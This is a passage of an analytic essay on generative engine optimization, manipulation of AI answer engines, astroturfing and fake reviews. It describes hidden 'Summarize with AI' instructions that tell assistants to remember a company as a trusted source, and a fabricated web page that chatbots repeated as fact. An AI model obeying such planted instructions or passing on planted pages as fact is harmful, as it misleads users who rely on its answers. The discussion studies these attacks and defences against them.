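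It is encouraging that such a small defence put crude manipulation at a disadvantage. But the optimizer searched for text that the models would rank highly and not flag, and a false statement in a neutral tone might do both. Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites with the original listings and rated their faithfulness at 91 out of 100 on average, but those rewrites came from one of the ordinary optimized strategies, not from the ones trained to avoid flags.

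It is also unclear what y should be in a shop. A rewrite may improve a toaster's listing without improving the toaster. If the clearer listing lifts a mediocre toaster above a good one with a dull description, the recommendation is worse. Bagga and colleagues acknowledge that a higher rank does not establish greater satisfaction or welfare, and that they studied only one seller rewriting at a time.

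### When retrieval is part of the test

All three experiments skipped retrieval and handed the rewritten page straight to the language model or ranker. SAGEO Arena, the test environment that Kim and colleagues built, restores this stage with 171,003 web pages and 2,700 questions. For each question they chose a page that had already reached the final ten, rewrote it, put it back in the collection and ran the search again. Rewriting the body text usually made the page less visible:

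| Rewrite of the body text | In the top 20 at retrieval | In the top 10 after reranking | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother prose | −1% | −9% | −1% |
| Added statistics | −2% | −10% | −4% |
| Easier language | −10% | −16% | −4% |
| Technical terms | −14% | −20% | −6% |
| AutoGEO | −36% | −42% | −22% |
| Average of ten methods | −9% | −16% | −6% |

The reranking column could only show losses, since every page started in the top ten. The retrieval losses also depend on the retriever, which was BM25. AutoGEO made pages much longer, which BM25 penalizes, and some rewrites replaced words such as "eating" with phrases people rarely search for, such as "alimentary routines". With an embedding retriever, AutoGEO's retrieval loss shrank from 36% to 2%.

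There is no single s, because each stage has its own score and one edit can raise one score and lower another. Easier language probably helps many readers, but pages rewritten that way lost a tenth of their places in the top 20. Edits that seem less useful to readers can also do well at retrieval. When three models rewrote the same pages, the short, keyword-heavy versions by Meta's LLaMA ranked best of the three in 42% of cases at retrieval, where keyword matching helped them, but in only 13% at reranking and 7% at the final stage. For a question about useful shortcuts in the text editor vim, LLaMA's page opened with an unrelated introduction, while GPT-5-mini's version listed the shortcuts.

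### A defence that treats rewriting as an attack

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) treat these same rewriting methods, including AutoGEO and the original methods of Aggarwal and colleagues, as attacks. They define a GEO attack as the "malicious application of a GEO method" to a page to get it cited and influence the answer. The attack pages keep the original facts and need not contain false statements or hidden instructions, so fact-checking can't find them. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the features these methods add, such as statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing, are just as typical of good, honest pages.

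For each of 100 questions, the researchers collected ten web pages and rewrote one of them seven times, each time with a different GEO method. They used 12 of the questions to build their defence, GEO Defender, and the other 88 to test it, which gave 616 tests. In each test, a reranker passed five of the ten pages to a language model, which wrote the answer.

GEO Defender has two parts:

- The first part adjusts the reranker. It learns from pairs of pages to place an original above its own rewrite, and to place another relevant page above the rewrite too. A further term in the training keeps it from disturbing the order of the untouched pages.
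- The second part is a written list of advice for the model that writes the answer. Another model compares cases in which the defence worked with cases in which it failed, and revises the list. The entries describe warning signs, and also signs that a suspicious-looking page is sound.

Without a defence, answers cited the rewritten page in 50.32% of tests, averaged over five models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GEO Defender cut this to 6.20%. With it, the other, "benign" pages received 94.12% as many citations as when no page had been rewritten, compared with 87.80% without the defence. Of the simpler defences, a filter for unnatural text caught only 15 of the 616 rewritten pages and wrongly flagged 252 benign ones. With a general warning in the prompt, answers still cited the rewritten page in 46.98% of tests. GEO Defender also worked against four rewriting methods excluded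 from its training.

These are large effects, but it is not clear that GEO Defender detects manipulators. In this benchmark, attack pages are those the researchers rewrote, and benign pages are those they left alone. Nobody rewrote a page for an honest purpose, so the system never had to distinguish an honest author from a dishonest one using the same method. The benign pages came from a live web search, and some of their owners may already have used GEO. If the owner of our review site used AutoGEO to reorganize a truthful comparison of antivirus programs, the result would be the kind of page that GEO Defender learns to push down.

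Like Hardt and colleagues' game, the training treats the original as the correct version and the change as something to undo. If a rewrite makes a muddled page clear, the reranker still learns to prefer the muddled version.

The headline figures have a related problem, because they count an attack as successful if the answer cites the rewritten page at all, and Li and colleagues don't report how often the same page was cited before the rewrite. The ordinary reranker let the rewritten page through in 345 of 616 tests, or 56%. Choosing five of the ten pages at random would include it 50% of the time, so the rewriting may have gained very little. A fair correction would return the page to its citation rate before the rewrite. GEO Defender cuts the rate to about an eighth, which looks more like penalizing the page than removing an unfair advantage.

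The 94.12% figure doesn't resolve the question either, because it covers only pages the researchers did not rewrite. If the defence suppressed an honest author's rewritten page, the benchmark would count that as a success. Li and colleagues also had a model compare defended answers with answers written from the untouched pages, and found almost no difference in quality. They did not make the same comparison for undefended answers, so we don't know whether the attacks made the answers worse.

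### Intent or mechanism

Li and colleagues write that optimization and manipulation "differ in intent rather than mechanism", and cite Martinez for this. Martinez does argue that both pursue the same objective, but the survey does not make intent the dividing line. It proposes four tests:

1. Do the facts and qualifications remain true?
2. Can readers verify the statistics, reviews and references?
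3. Does the page inform people instead of giving hidden commands to a model?
4. Does it disclose commercial intent and represent competitors fairly?

Li and colleagues' attack pages, as described, pass the first and third tests. They pass the second if the rewriting invents no evidence, and the experiment does not cover the fourth. By the standard of the survey that Li and colleagues cite, many of these pages could be legitimate optimization.

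The adjusted reranker's only inputs are a question and a page, so it gives two identical pages the same score even if they were written with opposite motives. If intent were the only difference between improving a page and gaming the selector, the reranker could not detect it. It can detect a style, however. The optimized strategies in E-GEO all converged on a similar one, which may be why GEO Defender also works on unseen methods.

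A more modest version of the idea is easier to defend. Engines seem to favour certain kinds of prose for reasons unrelated to how informative a page is, and removing that advantage would be reasonable. This would correct an error in s without implying that the author did anything wrong.

### What a quality test can decide

A quality test works best when someone can check the facts and compare two versions of the same page. Under this test, noting that a program's price doubles after a year counts as an improvement, but making up scan times does not. Stuffing a page with keywords until it is unpleasant to read would also fail, whatever the effect on the page's rank.

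The test works less well for edits that don't change a page's quality. If it rules them out, it rules out ordinary good practice, such as changing a page's title to the phrase people search for. If it allows them, it also allows the links that raised J.C. Penney in search results and any link farm that promotes a good page.

The label "gaming" also usually comes from whoever runs the system, as Miller and colleagues observe, and the system may be wrong. Suppose an engine fails to select an accurate safety warning because the warning is written in plain language. If an agency adds a few technical terms so that the engine selects it, the agency has gamed the score, but the engine's users are better off.

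The invented reader who had used an antivirus program for six years is an even harder case. This fake endorsement raises y if the program is good, because it leads more people to a suitable product, and lowers y if the program is bad. It would therefore pass a quality test in the first case and fail it in the second, although the owner deceived readers in the same way both times.

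## What manipulation means when the reader is a machine

Inventing an endorsement from a satisfied customer is manipulation in the ordinary sense of the word. But philosophers developed their accounts of manipulation for cases in which one person influences another, and the first reader of the invented endorsement may be a language model.

### Manipulating a person

Robert Noggle groups most theories of manipulation into three families in *The Ethics of Manipulation*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2018, revised March 2026). Some theories define manipulation as bypassing the target's reasoning, others as trickery, and others as pressure short of coercion.

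Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) defend a well-known theory of the first kind, which defines manipulation as influence that its target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they accept that online manipulation can cost people money, but consider the damage to people's autonomy a deeper harm. A teenager who nags for a new phone is an obvious counterexample to the theory. The teenager hides nothing, yet people commonly call nagging manipulative, along with guilt trips and peer pressure.

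On the trickery view, a manipulator tries to put something faulty into another person's mind. In Noggle's early version, beliefs, emotions and attention each have a standard. A belief should be true, for example, and attention should go to whatever matters for the choice. An advertisement that kept buyers looking at a program's awards and away from its renewal price would therefore count as manipulation even if every word were true. But the trickery view also has trouble explaining nagging, and the pressure view explains nagging but not tricks.

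Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features, such as concealment and playing on people's weaknesses, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill argues that, for many purposes, people can skip the definition, pick out the feature that provoked the charge of manipulation, and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem.

Two other accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are especially useful for web pages. One, by Massimo Renzo, handles the case where the quality test failed. Renzo thinks manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they actually have, and that this includes getting people to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Buyers do this when they choose a good antivirus program because of an invented customer's endorsement. On his account, the endorsement is manipulative even when it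 leads more readers to a suitable program.

Michael Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, meaning that the manipulator uses a method without regard to whether it shows the target any real reasons. This definition is useful for automated rewriting, where it can be hard to find anyone who intended a particular effect. The optimizer in Bagga and colleagues' shopping experiment, for example, arrived at a "neutral and trustworthy tone" by trial and error. On Klenk's account, people who publish whatever such a tool produces, without checking it, can still be manipulators. That is rather harsh when a site owner runs the tool only to gain rank and happens to get a clearer page.

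### When the target is a program

These philosophers were not considering retrievers such as BM25, which counts the words a page shares with a query. Such a retriever isn't aware of anything, so on the hidden-influence view either every edit manipulates it or none does. It also has no beliefs to corrupt and can't be made to feel guilty. A language model is a less clear case. It draws conclusions from what it reads, and a false page can lead it to a false conclusion, so it is at least natural to say that the author tricked the model.

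An example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow shows that one scheme can work in two ways. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him, brings him to the hospital and requests his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man tricks the officer but gets past the psychiatrist by gaming the system, and Noggle thinks philosophers still lack a good account of why that difference matters morally.

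Repeating a keyword to climb a ranking resembles what the man did to the psychiatrist, because the formula ranks the page regardless of what anyone thinks of it. The invented customer resembles the performance for the officer, because it works only if a reader takes it for real testimony. A promoter often needs both, since a page must reach the model before the model can repeat it. But the hospital story has no equivalent of the AI's user, who never sees the page, trusts the model's account of it, and spends money as a result.

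The usual explanations of why manipulation is wrong also suggest that the machine isn't wronged. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Treating a person this way is disrespectful, but using causal levers is the proper way to operate a ranking formula. A site owner who does so by putting the word "antivirus" in a page's title so that engines will retrieve it wrongs nobody.

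### The user as the person wronged

Suppose the seller of a house knows that the buyer's surveyor will test the walls with a damp meter. The night before, the seller runs a heater against the worst wall until its surface is dry. The meter gives a low reading, the surveyor reports it, and the buyer pays too much. The seller has wronged the buyer, not the meter, by spoiling an inspection the buyer depended on, even if the buyer never looked at that wall.

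A similar argument applies to answer engines:

1. The user relies on the engine to find evidence and weigh it.
2. Someone who changes the sources corrupts that weighing.
3. They do it covertly, so the user can't easily correct for it.
4. The user would object on learning of it.

If all four premises are true, that person has manipulated the user through the engine. Each premise is true of some edits but not others.

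The first premise holds for many users. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) quotes the search consultant Lily Ray, who says that people used to get ten links and do some research of their own, while "AI just gives you one answer". This is a consultant's impression, and reliance surely varies. Someone who asks for five antivirus reviews and then reads them relies on the engine only to search. Unlike a surveyor hired by a buyer, a site owner has promised the engine's users nothing, so the owner need not make the page easy to find or mention every rival product. But the owner still has a duty not to deceive people who will predictably act on what the page says, because that duty doesn't depend on a promise.

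The second premise depends on how much weight a page ought to have. An edit corrupts the weighing if it makes the engine give the page more weight than its contents deserve as evidence on the user's question. No engine can observe that weight directly, just as no search engine could observe a page's "true value". Some cases are still easy. The testimony of a customer who doesn't exist deserves no weight. The safety warning that an engine overlooked because of its plain language deserved more weight than it got, so adding technical terms made the weighing more accurate. Smoother prose that moves a page from sixth place to fourth is harder to judge.

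The third premise is too easy to satisfy. Users don't see when or why anyone edited the pages behind an answer, so even the owner who added the renewal price to earn a citation influenced them in a way they couldn't easily discover. If hidden influence were enough for manipulation, that honest edit would be as manipulative as the fake one. A defender of the theory could reply that influence is hidden in the relevant sense only if users don't expect it, and that users expect site owners to want readers but not to make readers up. This reply seems right, but it makes the argument depend mainly on the fourth premise.

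Users differ in what they would object to. Some dislike all marketing, while a devoted fan of a program might forgive a lie in its favour. Their answers vary less if the question is whether they would want the engine to give a page less weight if they knew how it came to say what it says. They would not mind that the owner chose a title to match their search, but they would mind the invented customer, since even the fan has to admit that such testimony is worthless as evidence. The philosopher Sarah Buss denies that autonomous people would reject all manipulation, and gives courtship as an example. But people who enjoy a little artifice from a suitor do not want it from an engine when they ask which program to buy.

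The argument also leaves out other victims. The shops that J.C. Penney pushed down the rankings had a complaint even if every shopper was happy with the dress. Nor does the argument show that manipulation is always wrong on balance. Noggle gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A cybersecurity agency that made up victims of an unsafe program might also protect real people, though it would have a moral reason to use true warnings instead if those worked.

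### Four cases

Following Barnhill's advice means finding the features that lead people to call something manipulation. Four cases, each the work of one person or company, help to separate these features. In the simplest case, the owner of the review site rewrites a truthful antivirus comparison in plain language, hoping that people will understand it and engines will cite it.

The second case is a company's list of the best companies in its field, with itself in first place. In *AI Search Has a Spam Problem*, Dan Petrovic of the SEO firm Dejan calls such lists spam because an engine can mistake them for independent rankings. Petrovic admits that Dejan publishes one too, "Best AI SEO Agencies to Watch in 2026", and ranks itself first. Someone submitted the page to the firm's collection of spam examples, and Petrovic accepted it. His excuse is that a firm that stops while its competitors continue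 will lose visibility for its clients. He also says the profiles in Dejan's list are detailed and knowledgeable, which may well be true.

Such lists seem to be common among ChatGPT's sources, but the figures are second-hand. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes a December 2025 study by the marketing firm Ahrefs, in which ChatGPT relied on blogs and online lists for about 67% of its recommendations. Nearly 80% of more than 1,000 cited blog posts had been updated that year. BGR concludes that recency mattered more than accuracy, but nobody can tell without knowing how recent and accurate the uncited posts were.

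In the third case, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He made up a contest in South Dakota, put himself first, and filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had agreed. Within 24 hours, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. He had also invented traffic officers famous for hula-hooping, and when the interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's AI Overview described their feats.

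The test shows that a single page can be enough, but the target was easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that almost nobody searches for the topic. It was a data void, a topic with so few good pages that whatever someone publishes dominates the results. A false page about antivirus programs would have to compete with thousands of reviews. Even in a data void, publishing a page did not always work. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself on top, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He suspects that his BBC article helped him because it repeated the claim, even though it said the claim was false.

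The fourth case involves hidden instructions, text that someone places in a page or link to command the AI that reads it. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding such instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a person clicks for a summary, the button also tries to make the assistant remember the company as a trusted source and favour it in later conversations. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. Its researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts and don't show how often the prompts worked.

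### Six tests

Each of these questions picks out a feature that might make an edit manipulative:

1. **Truth:** are the statements on the page true?
2. **Intent:** did the author mainly want to inform readers, and not just to move the engine?
3. **Usefulness:** does the content help a person who reads it?
4. **Visibility:** can a person see the text that the engine reads?
5. **Disclosure:** does the page make clear who is behind it and what they stand to gain?
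6. **Informed acceptance:** would users who knew how the page came about accept the weight that the engine gave it?

| Test | Plain-language rewrite | Self-ranking list | Hot-dog page | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Pass | Unclear, since "best" is an opinion | Fail | Doesn't apply to a command |
| Intent | Mixed | Usually fail | Fail, but to expose a flaw | Fail |
| Usefulness | Pass | Depends on the profiles | Fail | Fail |
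| Visibility | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Disclosure | Pass | Partial | Pass | Fail |
| Informed acceptance | Pass | Depends on the answer's wording | Fail | Fail |

The truth test doesn't apply to the hidden instruction, which is the clearest case of manipulation in the table. "Remember this company as a trusted source" is a command, and commands are neither true nor false. The visibility test flags the instruction but not the hot-dog page, where the lie was in plain view. The disclosure test doesn't flag that page either, because Germain published it under his own name on his own site, and anyone could see who benefited from the ranking.

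Judging by intent gives awkward results for both honest and misleading pages. The owner who rewrites a page in plain language wants citations as well as informed readers, and may want the citations more. Germain meant to fool the engines, but he did so to warn the public, and he chose a silly subject because he thought calling himself the best technology reporter might be unethical. His motive may justify the test, but it did not make the page less misleading to someone who asked about hot dogs without knowing about the experiment. Noggle also reports arguments by Marcia Baron and Kate Manne that people can manipulate others through recklessness or without consciously intending to.

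The tests give the most conflicting results for the self-ranking list, which is visible, may be useful, and makes a central claim that is a matter of opinion. A person who opens the list on Dejan's website can see that Dejan wrote it and discount the first place accordingly. Germain makes the same point about his own page, where a visitor might think, "maybe he's biased". A user has little to object to if an engine reports that Dejan ranks itself first, but if it reports only that Dejan is a leading agency, the user lacks the one fact needed to judge the claim, which is that Dejan made it.

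Informed acceptance therefore depends on the engine as well as the page. The company and the engine can share the blame for a misleading answer if the engine dropped the attribution and the company published the list expecting that. A list presented as an independent ranking is worse, since it would mislead a careful human reader too.

The informed acceptance test matches most people's likely reactions in all four cases, but partly because it relies on the other tests. Users would reject the hot-dog page because it is false and the hidden instruction because it is hidden. An engine also can't ask an informed user about every page, so it would have to use the other five tests to predict what that user would say.

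### What AI companies forbid their users to do

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has explicitly prohibited using the company's products to tamper with the sources behind search results or AI answers by planting content that misrepresents its "origin, authorship, or independence". Its example is "networks of sites posing as unaffiliated sources corroborating the same claims". Anthropic explains in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company says its rules already prohibited this, but were scattered across several sections.

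The clause is a version of the disclosure test. It permits the plain-language rewrite, a page full of search terms, and a hundred pages promoting one product, provided that the company publishes them openly as its own. Wanting to influence an answer engine doesn't violate the clause, so GEO as such is allowed. A company may rank itself first in a list it signs, but not in one on a site that poses as an independent reviewer.

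The three nouns cover different deceptions. A fake news site misrepresents its origin, and the invented antivirus customer misrepresents authorship. Three real bloggers who write under their own names but work from one company's script misrepresent their independence if they present their views as separate. If they say nothing about the company, it is less clear whether the clause on sources covers them, because it mentions only misrepresentation. One could argue that an undisclosed payment makes a review misrepresent its independence, because readers expect reviewers to mention being paid. A neighbouring rule covers people who "misrepresent or intentionally conceal" sponsorship, but it applies to messages meant to influence public opinion, officials or "other decision-makers", and it is unclear whether shoppers count.

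The clause would not cover the hot-dog page, because the page's origin was plain. Other parts of the policy might, since they forbid misleading information about people and events. The policy also separately bans fake reviews. The hidden instruction fits the clause better, because once it is in an assistant's memory, it can pass for the user's own preference, which misrepresents who wrote it. But an assistant's memory is not obviously a "source", and the policy's rule against prompt injection concerns Anthropic's own products.

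Disclosure here doesn't mean saying that an AI wrote the text. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the previous policy required human review and an AI label for automatically generated content meant for the public, and that the new policy no longer lists such content as a high-risk use. A company may therefore publish Claude's product comparisons under its own name, but attributing them to an invented expert would misrepresent who wrote them.

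The policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, and it doesn't cover how Claude should treat the pages it reads. A company that writes its fake review sites by hand, or with another developer's model, doesn't break Anthropic's rules, even if Claude later retrieves the sites and repeats them. Enforcement is difficult even against customers, because a request for ten antivirus reviews looks the same whether the customer plans to publish them on one site or on ten sites made to look unrelated. Rijo points out that Anthropic may now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the old policy referred to learning of one. The change makes enforcement easier, but it also makes mistakes more likely.

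According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas's paraphrase, the OpenAI rules closest to this issue forbid AI personas for covert influence operations, fake social media profiles, and content for political propaganda or astroturfing. Astroturfing means making one sponsor's message look like the spontaneous view of many people. These rules would cover many fake grassroots campaigns. The paraphrase doesn't mention sources for search engines or AI systems, so the rules would cover a network of commercial review sites only if it counted as astroturfing.

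Microsoft's report on hidden instructions is a security warning, not a rule for customers. It treats a hidden instruction as an attack on the assistant, whether a person, Claude or ChatGPT wrote it. This kind of defence can protect users from companies that no usage policy covers. But it works by detecting commands, so it can't catch pages that contain none, such as a list in which a company ranks itself or a page about hot dogs.

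## Astroturfing and the value of independent sources

An antivirus maker can invent fifty satisfied customers and spread their praise over forums, blogs and review sites. This is called astroturfing, after the artificial grass brand AstroTurf, because it imitates a grassroots movement. *QAnon Propaganda on Twitter as Information Warfare* (2022) describes the political version, in which participants in a centrally coordinated campaign pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently.

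Astroturfing makes a sponsored, coordinated campaign look like independent opinion. Neither sponsorship nor coordination is enough on its own. An advertisement has a sponsor, but readers can see that it is an advertisement. A privacy group that asks its members to complain about a program coordinates them, but it does so under its own name, and the members presumably share the complaint. When fifty customers praise a program because it works well, they agree without any plan, and this is the kind of agreement an astroturfer imitates.

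*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) describes astroturfing as obscuring the "who" and "why" of communication. Astroturfing can mislead people even if every sentence is true. Suppose the maker's staff scan one computer, which takes 14 minutes, and then post "a full scan takes 14 minutes on a mid-range laptop" under fifty names. Readers will conclude that fifty people tried the program on fifty laptops. No post contains that claim, so a fact-checker checking them one at a time would find nothing to correct.

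### Five reports or one

Suppose a buyer thinks a new antivirus program has a 10% chance of being good, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also a typical reviewer recommends 60% of good programs and 20% of bad ones. A recommendation is then three times as likely if the program is good, so by Bayes' theorem it triples the odds.

Five independent recommendations multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which brings them to 243 to 9 and the probability to 243/252, or about 96%. If four of the five are copies of the first, the odds triple only once, to 3 to 9, and the probability is 25%. A buyer who mistakes the copies for independent reports will still put it at about 96%.

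Even 25% is too high if the single source is the program's maker. A maker would praise a bad program as readily as a good one, so the praise leaves the probability at 10%.

In practice, buyers don't know whether the reports are independent. Let d be the chance, before reading them, that one hidden author is behind all five. If that author is an ordinary reviewer whose verdict appears under five names, the five recommendations multiply the odds by:

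[(1 − d) · 0.6⁵ + d · 0.6] / [(1 − d) · 0.2⁵ + d · 0.2]

For a maker who always publishes praise, the last term on each side of the division is simply d. The probability that the program is good then comes out as follows:

| Chance of one hidden author | If the author is a reviewer | If the author is the maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 96% |
| 1% | 80% | 48% |
| 10% | 42% | 16% |
| 50% | 27% | 11% |
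| 100% | 25% | 10% |

A 1% suspicion that the maker wrote all the reviews cuts the probability that the program is good in half. The drop is this large because independent reviewers are rarely unanimous. Five of them would all recommend a good program only 8% of the time, and a bad one about once in 3,000 times, while a maker who plants reviews gets unanimous praise every time. When five sources agree on something unlikely, their agreement is therefore also evidence that they have a common author.

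The table also shows how astroturfing harms honest people. If planted reviews become common enough that buyers see a 10% chance that the reviews they are reading are planted, five real reviewers who independently recommend a good new program raise the probability that it is good to only 16%.

### Whether a follower's opinion counts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave a general form of this argument in *Experts* (2001). He asked whether a novice should side with the larger group when experts disagree, and imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even though each of them is just as reliable as the guru.

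Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two people's belief in it. Their agreement changes the odds of H by:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket is what X's opinion is worth alone, and the second is what Y's opinion adds. A blind follower always agrees with X, so the second bracket is 1/1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman pointed out that someone who repeats X's opinions only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if the rate is the same for true and false claims. He called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

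A second source's agreement with a first adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. This can happen when the second source has separate access to the facts, as a second eyewitness does. It can also happen when the second source starts from the first's reasons, looks for flaws the first missed, and finds none. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how readily the second source could have said something different after the first had spoken.

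Sources that are only partly independent can still add a lot of evidence. Suppose four bloggers read one reviewer's recommendation, and each tries the program before deciding whether to repeat it. If each would repeat 80% of the reviewer's sound recommendations and 40% of the mistaken ones, each repetition doubles the odds that the recommendation is sound. Together, the reviewer and the four bloggers multiply the odds by 3 × 2⁴, or 48, which raises the probability from 10% to 84%. An engine that treated the five pages as one because they trace back to the same review would discard most of this evidence.

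In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady objected that Goldman's principle is not always true. Andrew Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, uses climate science to explain the objection. Most climate scientists rely on colleagues for much of what they believe about the climate, but they are good at telling which colleagues to rely on, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise. When people with this ability accept a claim, that is evidence for it, even if only a few of them have checked it.

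Like Alexandra, we find this persuasive, but it may not conflict much with Goldman's view. A scientist who can tell good research from bad is more likely to accept a colleague's claim when it is true, so that scientist is not what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector.

Coady extends the argument to rumours, arguing that people tend not to pass on stories they find implausible, so many people have already screened a rumour that has spread widely. Here Alexandra disagrees, because people who share a prejudice find false stories plausible if they fit it, as with the medieval libels against Jews. Research finds that workplace rumours tend to be accurate, but colleagues have a stake in the truth, some of them know the facts, and everyone knows who is unreliable. Few of these conditions hold for strangers repeating software recommendations on the web.

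The philosopher Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013, which Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates with a logic exam. You don't know the answer to a question, so you look at what three equally able friends have written. Beth and Chad agree and Anna doesn't, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. Lackey would say that Chad's agreement is additional evidence if he checked Beth's answer, or at least chose to copy from her because he had reason to think her reliable. If he copied blindly, his agreement adds no evidence, but Lackey thinks his irrationality explains this and that we need no special principle about dependence.

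Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies or is irrational. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, and millions of other people judge by how it struts. Each method is right 90% of the time. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions all say it is male. The size of the majority shouldn't settle the matter, because once one of them has applied the method correctly, anyone could predict what the rest would say. On Barnett's account, agreement that is certain in advance counts as only one judgment.

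Something similar could happen on the web if fifty reviewers tested an antivirus program with the same free set of sample viruses, which happened to contain only viruses the program catches. Their fifty verdicts would provide about as much evidence as one, even though no reviewer had hidden anything. Sources can thus depend heavily on each other without anyone doing wrong, and an engine that ignores this will overcount honest pages as well as planted ones. Astroturfing is wrong because the sponsor pretends the sources are independent.

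Even if the objections to Goldman are right, planted reviews add no evidence to the maker's own claims. An invented customer cannot vet those claims, and anyone who knew the plan could predict every post. The objections do support counting the word of a real customer who hears a maker's claim, tries the program, and then repeats the claim.

### Fabricated posts in China

Astroturfing is hard to study because it works by going unnoticed. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) studied it in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* using leaked emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of fewer than half a million people in south-eastern China. An anonymous blogger had published the emails in 2014. Government workers had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for them, so the 2,341 emails gave the researchers 43,757 posts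 that they knew were fabricated.

People in China call those who write such posts the "50 cent party", after a rumour that the government pays them 50 cents for each one. King and colleagues found no sign of such payments, or of bots. More than 200 government agencies had contributed 99.3% of the posts, and almost all the writers were government employees, who probably wrote them as part of their jobs.

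Journalists, academics and social media users had nearly all believed that members of the 50 cent party argued with the government's critics. King and colleagues checked 128 posts by users whom others had accused of belonging to it, and 65% contained argument or taunts against foreign countries. In a random sample of 200 leaked posts, none did. About 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary martyrs. They came in bursts, some just after riots or an explosion, and the researchers infer that the government wanted to change the subject. Ordinary users had therefore been accusing the wrong people, and using argumentativeness to detect fabricated posts would have flagged genuine posts and missed the fabricated ones.

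Few of the posts needed to be false, since a tribute to martyrs makes hardly any factual claims. The government office deceived readers by arranging for thousands of tributes to appear at once, as if citizens had been moved to write them.

To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, the researchers looked in other counties for accounts with ten or fewer followers that commented on a county government's page. They posed as ordinary citizens and asked the owners, in flattering terms, whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance". Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known members from the leak and 19% of a random sample of other users. Only 6.5% of the people they contacted responded, but the first two figures are impressively close.

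The study's most famous estimate, 448 million fabricated posts a year, is much less certain. The researchers extrapolated it from one district to a province and then to the country. Applying the district's rate of about 0.53 posts per internet user directly to China's 618 million users would give roughly 330 million. The researchers also could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

### Effects on readers and buyers

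In an experiment reported in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) showed 2,353 people pro-Russian astroturfing comments on three issues. The comments could change people's opinions and made them less certain of those opinions. The researchers also tested three kinds of advance warning, called inoculation. Only a warning that refuted the specific arguments in the comments helped, and the protection did not last.

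In a companion study, *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, Zerback and Töpfl found that a few comments were enough to shift what readers thought other people believed in the intended direction. This result is more worrying for answer engines, which often summarise what "users say" about a product and can pass a false impression of public opinion on to people who never saw the comments. But both studies used political comments and human readers, so they don't show how strongly a language model would react.

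Fake reviews are the commercial form of astroturfing. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, using the roughly 16% that Yelp's filter had flagged as suspicious as a stand-in for fake ones. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews. Chains, which depend less on Yelp, had fewer of them. Restaurants that faced more competition received more suspicious negative reviews. A separate set of businesses that Yelp caught buying reviews in a sting supported the main results, which suggests that the patterns reflect real fraud and not just how the filter works.

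He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, observed Amazon sellers buying reviews in large private Facebook groups, so they did not need a filter. Research assistants visited random groups every week from October 2019 to June 2020 and sampled the products on offer, according to a related paper, *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024). They found about 1,500 products whose sellers were known to be buying reviews, and the researchers then tracked those products on Amazon.

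The list included many kinds of products, some of which already had plenty of reviews and high ratings. Buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in a product's average rating. He and colleagues used a sharp, temporary change in Amazon's policy to test for causation, and found that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales.

They also tested the best excuse for fake reviews, that a good new product needs a few to get noticed. If most of the sellers had good products, ratings should have held up once real customers arrived. Instead, after sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for young products. Most of the sellers were apparently promoting poor products. The excuse may still hold for some sellers, but buyers who trust a new product with suspiciously good reviews will usually regret it.

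In these groups, sellers bought only positive reviews, whereas Luca and Zervas found signs of attacks on competitors. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* offers a plausible explanation. On Amazon, a seller who harms one rival shares the benefit with all its other rivals. A restaurant with one competitor across the street would keep much more of the benefit.

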